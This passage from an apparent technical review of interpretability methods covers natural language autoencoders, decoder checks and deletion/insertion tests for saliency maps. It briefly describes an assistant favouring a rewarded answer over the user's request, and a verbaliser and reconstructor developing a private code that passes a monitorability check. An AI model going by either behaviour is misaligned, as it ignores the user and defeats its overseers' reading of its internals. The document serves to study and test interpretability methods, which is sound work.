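The preparatory summaries are guesses, so other researchers tested the effect of bad guesses. They trained two autoencoders for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For one, Claude wrote its best guesses as usual, and for the other it wrote statements that were related to the passage but false. A language model then judged how many of the finished autoencoders' claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

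| Summaries used in preparation | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that began with false statements reconstructed the representations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's claims also became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

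A reconstruction can be accurate even when the description is wrong, because the reconstructor needs only text that varies with the representation in a regular way. Suppose a verbaliser for the two-patch model always reports 1 minus the mean brightness. For a mean of 0.6, it writes "0.4". If the reconstructor has learned to subtract the reported number from 1, it recovers 0.6 exactly. It gets the highest possible score, even though the description is wrong for every input whose mean isn't 0.5.

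Training does remove text that doesn't help reconstruction. In a companion experiment, every summary at first ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training. It didn't help the reconstructor because it was the same for every passage. False statements that change with the passage can still give the reconstructor a lot of information.

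The false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may account for much of the score. An autoencoder trained to write only the final paragraph, which describes the last word, still reached 0.67. The experiment used one fairly small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones, but a high score clearly doesn't require true statements. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims than either of these autoencoders but scored lower, at about 0.61.

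Reconstruction accuracy is therefore evidence that a description contains information about the representation, but very weak evidence that any particular sentence in it is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the two separately by scoring descriptions with an autoencoder's own reconstructor. The right description scored better than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than a copy with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. The "true" description in this test was the verbaliser's own text, which may already have contained false claims, so the result mainly shows that adding another false claim often doesn't worsen the score.

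*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also argues, on philosophical grounds, that a sentence can identify a representation without describing what it does, much as a serial number identifies a machine. Lek and colleagues have tried to improve the training signal by having the reconstructor model the whole range of representations that fit a description, instead of making a single guess. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but the new reward still doesn't check whether a claim is true.

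### Checking a decoder

Researchers have several ways to find out how much of a reconstruction comes from the decoder. The two-patch decoder trained on pictures lit from the left illustrates what these methods can and can't detect. Given a mean of 0.6, it returns (0.8, 0.4), and it adds the same difference of 0.4 between the patches whatever the mean.

The simplest check is to run the reconstruction back through the model and compare its representation with the original input's. This catches decoder errors about anything the model represents. If the decoder had returned (0.9, 0.5), it would have failed the check because the mean is 0.7, not 0.6. But (0.8, 0.4) passes, as does every other pair with a mean of 0.6. Metamers also pass, including those that look like static.

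If the picture of the red hat failed the check by giving a clearly different representation from the original, the encoder must have kept the colour and the decoder must have failed to use it. *Seeing Without Seeing* describes a related check, which gives the generator a picture's true features, without the errors from a brain scan. Methods guided by text still returned pictures with similar content but a different appearance, so better brain data alone wouldn't fix the mismatch.

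The check is weaker for natural language autoencoders. Images are re-encoded by the model under study, which doesn't change to suit the decoder, but text is re-encoded by a reconstructor that was trained alongside the verbaliser. The reconstructor and verbaliser can develop a private code, like the one that replaced 0.6 with 0.4.

**Sampling several reconstructions** from one representation is possible if the decoder includes some randomness. If the hat is red in one picture and green in another, the representation probably doesn't fix its colour. Agreement is harder to interpret because the decoder may be supplying the detail. The left-lit decoder would return the same edge every time, and a generator whose training images showed only red Christmas hats would keep drawing them red. For text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions of neighbouring tokens and found that recurring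 claims were more likely to be true. A verbaliser can also repeat a mistake, so recurrence is more useful for choosing which claims to investigate than for confirming them.

**Retraining the decoder on other data** is the most direct test of a prior. A decoder trained on pictures lit from the right would return (0.4, 0.8). The edge would flip while the representation stayed the same, so the edge must come from the training pictures. However, two decoders can still share an assumption if their training data do. The experiment with false summaries was a test of this kind and showed that most of what the verbaliser wrote depended on its preparation.

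Dingeto used a similar check to look for private codes. In artificial stories whose facts were all known, the reconstructor often depended on false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with a separately trained one, this dependence mostly disappeared, but the dependence on true claims remained. Private codes seem to be less of a problem in the released autoencoders. Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword their descriptions, and the reconstructor could use the reworded versions almost as well as the originals.

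One test is to **randomise the signal or the model**. Feeding the left-lit decoder a random mean of 0.5 gives (0.7, 0.3). The edge remains, so it can't be evidence about the input. Shirakawa and colleagues' shuffled brain data served the same purpose, and the rate of convincing results from such data is the denominator of Kamitani and Shirakawa's ratio. For a fair comparison, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure, including any selection of the best picture.

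Researchers can also replace the model's trained weights with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. If a decoder fitted to the random network produces equally good pictures, the pictures give little evidence of what the model learned in training. They could still be accurate, since an untrained network can preserve much of its input.

To test methods that describe language models, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a model the original text instead of another model's representation. The model did just as well on some tasks used to evaluate verbalisers, so success on those tasks can't show that a verbaliser has revealed anything about the inside of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the same is probably true of their own evaluations.

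**Editing the reconstruction and intervening** tests whether the model uses what the reconstruction describes, which none of the other checks shows. For the rabbit couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's representation at the end of the first line. When they made the added difference large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

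This shows that the description can be turned into a change that affects the model as expected. It doesn't confirm the rest of the description, because anything both versions share, including the invented white jacket, largely cancels out in the subtraction. The change might also make the model write "mouse" in any context, whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit".

A second experiment partly addresses this. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a push that made odd answers more common, and it worked better than a random push. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the push can't simply have promoted the words in the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured the model's belief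 about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reads the result more cautiously, suggesting that the push acts like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the representation influences the answer, but it is still unclear whether it is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

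## What deletion and insertion tests can decide

Researchers also check saliency maps by intervening, usually on the input. They remove the parts that a map ranks as important and see how the output changes. The standard versions of this check come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). At the time, most people judged a map by whether it highlighted the object that a person would have outlined. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, in which case this method would penalise a map for correctly highlighting the road.

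Their *deletion test* starts with the whole image and removes pixels in the map's order of importance, most important first. After each step, it records the probability the model gives to the label. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranks the pixels the model depends on highest, the probability falls early, so a lower score is better. The *insertion test* starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels in the same order. The probability should rise early, so a higher score is better.

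Suppose an image has three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*. The model ignores *c* and outputs 0.9 if *a* or *b* is present and 0.1 otherwise. We compute the area with the trapezoid rule, averaging the outputs before and after each step and then averaging over the three steps. Deleting in the order *a*, *c*, *b* gives step averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, so the score is 0.77.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score (higher is better) |
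|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

The deletion test gives the last two orders the same score, although only one of them starts with a part the model uses. The insertion test gives those two different scores but doesn't detect the mistake of ranking the useless *c* above *b*. You need both scores to identify the best order.

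If the model needed both *a* and *b*, deletion, not insertion, would separate the last two orders. The best possible deletion score would fall from 0.50 to 0.23, and 0.50 would become the worst. Deletion scores are therefore useful only for comparing maps for the same model and the same images.

Papers also use the names differently. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines a deletion curve that removes the least important parts first. If both tests replace missing pixels the same way, the deletion area is 1 minus the insertion area, so it adds no new information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts both tests to language models. It removes 5% of the tokens at a time and tracks how often the prediction flips, so a high deletion score is good.

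Møller and colleagues also point out that the order with the largest insertion area gives the best set of parts at every size only if each best set contains the smaller ones. Suppose *a* alone gives an output of 0.6, while *b* and *c* together give 0.9 but do nothing separately. The best single part is *a* and the best pair is *b* and *c*, so an order that starts with the best part cannot have the best pair as its first two.

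### What to put in the gap

Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value and inserted pixels into a blurred version of the image. The blurred background avoids sharp outlines, which on a plain canvas might make an oval region look like a balloon. Blurring didn't work well for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

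Constant values cause a different problem, which Jain, Salman and colleagues call *missingness bias* (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022). When they blacked out square patches of photographs, the classifier ResNet-50 started to predict labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of an image was black, the network's labels had little to do with what was still visible.

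This bias can make the test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked image regions for ResNet-50 in four ways. Three rankings came from applying LIME to ResNet-50 itself, to a copy trained from a different random start, and to a vision transformer. The fourth was random. Blacking out the top-ranked regions changed ResNet-50's predicted label at about the same rate for all four rankings, so the test couldn't be used to distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

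Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they can run with some patches left out altogether. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept giving sensible labels, and its own LIME explanation beat the other three. The method only works for models that accept a variable number of patches. It also can't remove anything smaller than a patch, or a property like colour that covers the whole image.

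For other networks, the result depends heavily on the filler. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 saliency methods with fillers including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking changed greatly between fillers.

Even for a linear model, the order in which patches should be removed depends on how the test removes them. Suppose the score is 0.3 times the brightness of a left patch plus 0.7 times the brightness of a right patch, and the brightnesses are 0.8 and 0.2. Setting the left patch to zero lowers the score by 0.24, and zeroing the right patch lowers it by 0.14, so the left patch should go first. But if removing a patch means darkening it by 0.1, the reductions are 0.03 and 0.07, and the right patch should go first. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, gradient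 times input is among the best methods if removed pixels become zero, while plain gradient maps are among the best if removal adds random noise.

The insertion test ranked the methods much more consistently, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to its use of images unfamiliar to the network. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images. The test begins with an image made entirely of filler, and a map does well if it gets the network out of that state quickly. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion's early steps stay close to the original image. Picard and colleagues confirm that deletion uses more familiar images, but it is the test whose rankings depend most on the filler.

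Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can put back what the test removed, as in Kolek and colleagues' example of the car and the traffic light. Picard and colleagues describe a further problem, using the example of a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. The generator would replace deleted snow with more snow, but it would also replace a deleted dog with snow, which adds evidence for "husky".

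Their own filler is an image designed for each network so that the last layer before the output receives values close to zero. It removed more information than the standard fillers while staying closer to familiar images. However, designing it requires access to the network's internals, and the search may not find the best image. A simpler precaution is to use several fillers, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does by averaging its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. This makes it harder to pick a filler that favours one method, though it doesn't remove any bias the fillers share.

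### Retraining the model

Another approach is to train on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels, up to a chosen percentage, with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the result. Accuracy should fall more when the ranking is better.

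Their control experiment shows how misleading the ordinary test can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also made artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

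Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on real photographs, and often worse. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random.

Retraining takes a lot of computing time, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each altered dataset. More seriously, they no longer tested the network they set out to explain. Suppose that *c* usually appears alongside *a* and *b* in the training data, but the original model ignores *c*. If a map correctly ranks *a* and *b* at the top and the test removes them, a new network can learn to use *c*, and accuracy may hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide each other in this way. A fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence about a map than no fall.

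The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the gaps, as the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on selected pixels may have done. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right. After the test removed the object, a retrained network could still infer the side from the gap's position, so a good map would get a bad score.

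This leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, black-and-white images showing which pixels a map had selected. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The leak may partly explain why ROAR found that some popular methods did worse than random, because random masks don't reveal the label.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four directly adjacent ones and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels at once. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily recognise the smooth filling.

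Rong and colleagues judged each filler by whether two versions of the test agreed, one removing the most important pixels first and the other removing the least important first. With a constant filler, the two rankings of eight saliency methods had a correlation of about zero. Among the four variants of integrated gradients they compared, the smoothed one came last in one ranking and first in the other. With the new filler, the correlation rose to about 0.6. Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so they could skip it. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, while ROAR took over an hour.

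Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong, and ROAD still has two weaknesses. Filling a gap from its neighbours leaves broad shapes and colours in place, so a network may still recognise an object that the test was meant to remove. The shape of the mask also still affects the score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed saliency maps without using the model, so the smoothing couldn't have added information about the model. Yet in most comparisons it lowered the average accuracy under ROAD, which counts as an improvement in the map.

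### True to the model or true to the data

Better fillers can't settle every disagreement, because "removing a feature" can reasonably mean two things. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examine both meanings in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* using *Shapley values*, the average effects that SHAP estimates. To calculate them, you need the model's output when it has only some of the features, so you have to choose what replaces the rest.

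The *interventional* approach fills in the missing features with values from the whole dataset, ignoring how they relate to the known features. The *observational* approach uses only values that tend to occur with the known features. If we know that a person is two metres tall but not what they weigh, the interventional approach may fill in 45 kilograms, while the observational approach will fill in something heavier.

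The interventional approach can test a model on people who couldn't exist. The observational approach avoids this but can assign importance to features the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model didn't use body mass index, but the observational approach still gave it some importance because it is correlated with the features the model did use. For a linear model, the interventional value is a feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature with zero weight always gets zero.

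Two further experiments show when each approach is useful. For a model that predicted loan defaults, Chen and colleagues let imaginary applicants change their top-ranked features to the average value. Applicants who followed the interventional ranking reduced their predicted risk much more than those who followed the observational ranking. In the other experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because it shared credit among related genes, even when the model used only one of them.

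Someone asking why a model gave a particular output, like the loan applicant, needs an explanation that is true to the model. Realistic fillers, which replace snow with more snow, make the test more true to the data. So does retraining, because a new network can learn whatever the remaining pixels reveal. Testing the model itself therefore requires some unfamiliar inputs, and it is better to report which filler was used than to look for one that suits every purpose.

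### Maps designed to score well

If the tests measured faithfulness well, the map with the best score should be the best explanation. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested this by creating maps that directly maximise the insertion score. For each image, their program finds a series of nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, choosing each mask to make the label's score as high as possible. It then averages them into one map. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

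| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 |
| Optimised, with internal constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 |

Integrated gradients has the best deletion score in the table and the worst insertion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports a similar pattern: sharp maps do well on deletion and spread-out maps do well on insertion. Integrated gradients tends to produce grainy maps, so the deletion test often blacks out scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues' random rankings showed that this can make an image unrecognisable to a network even if those pixels weren't especially important, so the method's deletion score is weak evidence in its favour.

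The optimised maps had by far the best insertion score, but they were fragmented and had the worst deletion score. Zhang and McMillan then ran the same optimisation on completely black images. For 93% to 100% of the targets, convolutional networks gave the resulting patterns the requested label. The optimiser could create evidence that wasn't in the image, as in Wagner and colleagues' search for a limousine in a photograph of a lizard.

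They also checked whether the network reached the label the same way it had for the original photograph. In one of its last layers, they switched off channels one at a time, each time choosing the one that mattered most to the original prediction, until the label's probability halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. Other methods kept 38% to 46% of their insertion score, while the optimised maps kept 82%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference. The optimised maps had therefore mostly worked through other channels, so they were poor explanations of the original prediction despite their high scores.

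Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking any optimisation step that would move the network's internal values further from those for the original photograph. The constrained maps still had a higher insertion score than Grad-CAM's, and kept only 42% of that score when the important channels were turned off. This internal check also has limits, because every partly masked image changes the network's internal values somewhat, and nobody knows how much change is too much. On a vision transformer, a version of the check that masked patches didn't separate the optimised maps from those of two established methods.

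Møller and colleagues also optimise the area under the curve but report more encouraging results. They train one network to produce maps for all images, which probably leaves less room for tricks tailored to a single photograph. Their maps also did well on other measures, including stability under small changes to the input and dependence on the model's weights. These measures don't compare the model's internal computation on the masked and original images, so they might not reveal the problem that Zhang and McMillan found.

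Deletion and insertion tests are therefore more useful for rejecting maps than for approving them. We have little reason to trust a map that can't beat a random ranking under several fillers, but beating one is a fairly easy test to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

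### The same score on any picture

These tests can't be used to decide whether to show people the original input or a reconstruction. A program needs the model, the original input and a ranking of the input's parts to calculate a score, but it doesn't need the picture on which a designer later draws the ranking. Suppose a map ranks a dog's head first, its body second and the sofa third. A deletion test would remove the same pixels from the same photograph and return the same score whether the designer drew the map over the photograph, a reconstruction or a blank rectangle.

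Deleting parts of the reconstruction wouldn't solve this. It would show how the model responds to the reconstruction, which is a different input.

A closer equivalent for reconstructions is an *output-match test*. If *x* is the original, *x̂* the reconstruction and *f* the model, the test measures

*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x̂*))

where *d* is a distance between outputs, as in the definition of a simplified input. Neukirch and colleagues used a simple version when they counted how many of their reconstructions kept the same top label. In the two-patch example, the reconstruction (0.6, 0.6) has a distance of zero. This test is less strict than comparing representations, which is what the variance explained does for verbal reconstructions, because two different representations can lead to the same output.

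The original input always scores perfectly on the output-match test, since *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) = 0, and a reconstruction can at best tie it. If output match were the only standard, there would be no reason to show anything but the original. But a photograph passes because it still contains everything, including what the model ignored. A useful score must therefore also reward removing information.

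Kapishnikov and colleagues do this for saliency maps with the *Performance Information Curves* they introduced alongside XRAI. They start with a blurred photograph and sharpen its regions in the order given by the map. At each stage, they run the classifier and measure the picture's information content by its compressed file size, as a fraction of the original's. One version of the curve plots accuracy against this fraction, and another plots the label's probability relative to its original value. A larger area under either curve means the classifier recovered its answer from less information.

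They use file size because counting pixels would penalise maps that highlight connected regions. Scattered pixels can suggest the content of a whole image, while the same number in one block might show only a patch of fur. Using file size reduces this advantage because scattered detail compresses badly, and it also suits XRAI, which highlights connected regions. For ResNet-50, the areas for the probability version were 0.760 for Grad-CAM, 0.749 for XRAI, 0.445 for a random map and 0.315 for gradient times input.

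The same two measurements could compare an original with a reconstruction or a simplified input. The original would always be at (1, 1), with all of its information and all of its output. Suppose a reconstruction had 40% of the original's file size, a simplified input had 15%, and both kept 95% of the label's original probability. Both would have removed a lot of information while changing the output only slightly, and the simplified input would have removed more. A reconstruction with 98% of the original's file size would simplify almost nothing, however well its output matched.

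File size is only a rough measure of how much a picture leaves out. Model metamers that look like static would match the output closely but compress very badly, so they would seem to contain more information than the photograph. That might be a fair penalty for a picture nobody can read, but it would mismeasure what the model retained. File size also doesn't reveal invented details, because a red Christmas hat takes up about as much space as a grey one.

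A tool could also pass a test based on matching labels and small file size by showing the same small picture of a husky for every photograph that the model labelled "husky". The picture would reveal nothing about the particular photograph. Comparing the probabilities of all the labels would make this harder. A stronger test would be to make the same edit to the original and the reconstruction, such as turning the snow green, and compare how the model's output changes. If the model relied on the snow, its output would change for the original but not for a stock picture without snow.

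## Which form lets people predict the model?

Deletion and insertion scores don't depend on which picture is under the heatmap, but people may understand a model better from one picture than from another. *Simulatability* measures this understanding by how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions.

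An explanation can let people predict a model's output without teaching them anything about the reasons for it. If a tool printed "tabby cat" in the corner of every photograph that the model labelled "tabby cat", people would predict the label perfectly. One way to prevent this is to show people explanations for some photographs and then have them predict the output for new ones without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, prefers this design because people can succeed only by learning something general about the model. It criticises an earlier experiment for always showing the same images first without explanations and then with them, because people might improve through practice alone. The thesis also found that none of the faithfulness metrics it considered predicted when heatmaps would be useful to people.

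Many studies don't measure whether people can predict the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted it. Someone could give high ratings and still be unable to predict what the model will do next. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. That tests whether people can recognise the concept, but not whether they can predict the model's label.

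### Masking a reconstruction with a heatmap

*Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) makes the most direct comparison between inputs and reconstructions. It combines a reconstruction with a Grad-CAM map to show both where a classifier detected evidence and what it detected there.

Their classifier was a ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer turns a photograph into a 7×7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a decoder to reconstruct the photograph from this grid. The decoder had no access to earlier layers, so everything in its pictures came from either the grid or its own prior.

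Training minimised a weighted sum of three errors:

0.2 *L*(pixels) + 0.4 *L*(structure) + 0.4 *L*(representation)

The pixel error is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the photograph. The structure error uses a standard measure of image similarity that agrees better with human judgements of quality. The representation error is the squared difference between the grids the classifier computes for the reconstruction and for the photograph. Giulivi and colleagues added this error because a decoder trained only to match photographs might learn to draw what was really there, even when the classifier had got it wrong. Training on the pixel and structure errors still encourages this.

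The final picture, which they call a perception visualization, gives each pixel the value

*p* = (1 − *m*) + *m* × *y*

where *y* is the pixel's value in the reconstruction and *m* is its Grad-CAM score for the chosen label, from 0 to 1. Where the score is 1, the reconstruction appears unchanged, and where it is 0, the picture is white. A dark pixel of 0.2 with a score of 0.75 becomes 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4, so it looks paler. One drawback is that a white area could be unimportant, or it could be important and white, like snow.

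In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a neon sign as a television, and the visualization shows a rectangle that looks like a screen. Giulivi and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few neon signs. In another example, the classifier correctly found a chair, but the Grad-CAM map also covered a table. The reconstruction shows a second chair where the table was.

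The mask is less helpful when Grad-CAM can't separate two labels. Giulivi and colleagues criticise Grad-CAM using a photograph whose "cat" and "laundry basket" maps are essentially the same. But their method would multiply the same reconstruction by nearly the same mask, so its pictures for the two labels would also be nearly identical. A viewer might see that the reconstruction looks more like a cat, but wouldn't see what counted in favour of the basket.

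### Better on errors, worse on correct answers

Giulivi and colleagues tested the method in an online survey of 98 people recruited through mailing lists for graduate students in subjects related to machine learning. One group saw Grad-CAM maps and the other saw perception visualizations. Both groups tried to identify the model's prediction for each of the same 30 photographs.

The model was right about 16 of the photographs and wrong about 14, and the participants didn't know which. For each photograph, they could choose from four labels or say that they couldn't tell. One label was the model's prediction. The others named objects in the photograph, with random labels added if there weren't enough.

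| What people got | Correct when the model was wrong | Correct when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.3% | 95.9% |
| Masked reconstruction | 35.0% | 75.5% |

Random guessing among the four labels would score 25%, so people with Grad-CAM did much worse than chance on the model's errors. This is probably because they could see the original photograph under the heatmap and named what was in it, such as a neon sign. Doing so works when the model is right, but it always failed on the 14 errors, because Giulivi and colleagues had chosen photographs for which the model predicted none of the objects present. The reconstruction gave people some idea of what the model had mistaken the objects for, although they still missed almost two-thirds of the errors.

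When the model was right, people predicted its output less accurately with the reconstructions than with Grad-CAM, which Giulivi and colleagues attribute to the reconstructions' lower visual clarity. Over all 30 photographs, the two groups did about equally well, with 55% correct for Grad-CAM and 57% for the reconstructions. But the model misclassified nearly half of these photographs, which would be unusual for a working classifier. If a model were wrong 10% of the time, and people's accuracy on its right and wrong outputs stayed the same, they would predict 87% of its outputs with Grad-CAM and 71% with the reconstructions. They would predict more outputs with the reconstructions only if the model were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

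That isn't a serious objection for debugging, the use Giulivi and colleagues had in mind. A developer looking through a model's mistakes can ignore the cases where it was right. But the developer already knows what the model predicted and wants to know why. The survey shows that the reconstructions made the wrong label easier to guess, but not whether they helped people find the cause of an error.

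The Grad-CAM survey was completed by 58 people and the reconstruction survey by 40. The software assigned people to the two surveys in turn, so probably at least 18 gave up on the reconstructions. Giulivi and colleagues suspect that the poor picture quality put them off. If those who left found the task hardest, 35.0% is too high. But even if 18 more people had finished and got every error wrong, the average would still have been 24%, far above 8.3%. The small number of photographs is a bigger concern, since a different set of 14 errors could have given quite different results.

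The survey also leaves three things unclear:

- No group saw the photographs without any explanation, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM helped at all.
- No group saw the reconstruction without the mask, so the mask may have contributed little.
- The paper describes the input images as "shown paired with their explanation", which could mean that the reconstruction group saw the originals too. If they did, then the reconstructions led some people away from a correct answer that was in plain view.

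Giulivi and colleagues also trained a second decoder on a different set of images, 8,000 photographs from ImageNet. In their examples, the main features, such as a train, a dog and a television, still appeared. This makes it less likely that these features came from the first decoder's training set, though both sets consist of ordinary photographs and could give the decoders similar priors.

The results fit Vondrick and colleagues' finding that people who saw only HOG inversions performed about as well as the detector on cars. In both studies, people came closer to the model's errors when they saw a picture made from its representation.

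### Natural photographs against synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) report a result that seems to favour real photographs. They studied feature maps, the grids that Grad-CAM combines. To find out what a feature map responds to, researchers often use an optimiser to create a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible. Borowski and colleagues compared these synthetic images with real photographs that also activate the map strongly.

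Participants saw reference images for one feature map of the Inception V1 network, some that activated the map strongly and others that hardly activated it. They then looked at two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the map more. The first experiment had 10 participants, and the second had 23.

In the first experiment, people were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic references. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. People without any references did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, experts did no better than people without experience of these networks, and both groups did better with photographs.

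Showing people more reference images improved their accuracy, especially for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, it rose to 72% and 91%. A single photograph contains many things that could have activated the map, but nine photographs may have only one or two things in common. The weakly activating ones help rule out other explanations. People can therefore work out what activates the map from photographs that also contain irrelevant details.

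One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how models behave on natural images. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the study doesn't show which kind of reference would be better for predicting responses to unusual inputs. The test was also easy by design, since each pair contained one photograph with very high activation and one with very low activation.

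The study doesn't contradict Giulivi and colleagues, because it concerns parts of a network, not single decisions. Its synthetic images aren't reconstructions of any input, its reference photographs aren't the input being explained, and there was no wrong label to discover. In Giulivi and colleagues' survey, the photograph was misleading because it showed an object that the model had mistaken for something else. Borowski and colleagues' photographs were examples of what the feature map responded to, so looking at their content was a good strategy.

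### Sketches that include the answer

An explanation can also be a drawing. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns a photograph into a small number of curved strokes. A classifier first predicts concepts, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and uses them to choose a label, such as "surprised". Grad-CAM finds the part of the face that matters for each concept, and the program draws its first strokes from the lines there. It then adjusts the strokes to make the sketch's CLIP vector more similar to those of the photograph and the predicted label, with a penalty for sharp curves.

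In user studies of facial expressions, people interpreted these sketches more quickly than heatmaps or simple line drawings. The sketches also helped people without medical training diagnose skin lesions. These results are encouraging for simplified inputs, since a sketch leaves out most of the photograph.

But the program is designed to make the sketch resemble the predicted label. If the classifier calls a neutral face "surprised", the strokes may move towards a surprised face even if the classifier relied on something else. People would then find the label easy to infer because the sketch was drawn to resemble it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the sketch goes beyond the original model and don't claim to reveal the model's internal mechanism. Fast and accurate predictions therefore show that the sketches communicate the label well, but not that they are faithful to how the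 classifier chose it.

### Turning a feature down and up

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of original images, heatmaps and reconstructions in *From Activation to Intervention*. Like Borowski and colleagues, they wanted to explain features inside a network. They found the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrote each patch's vector of 1,024 numbers as a combination of about 32 features from a list of 16,384.

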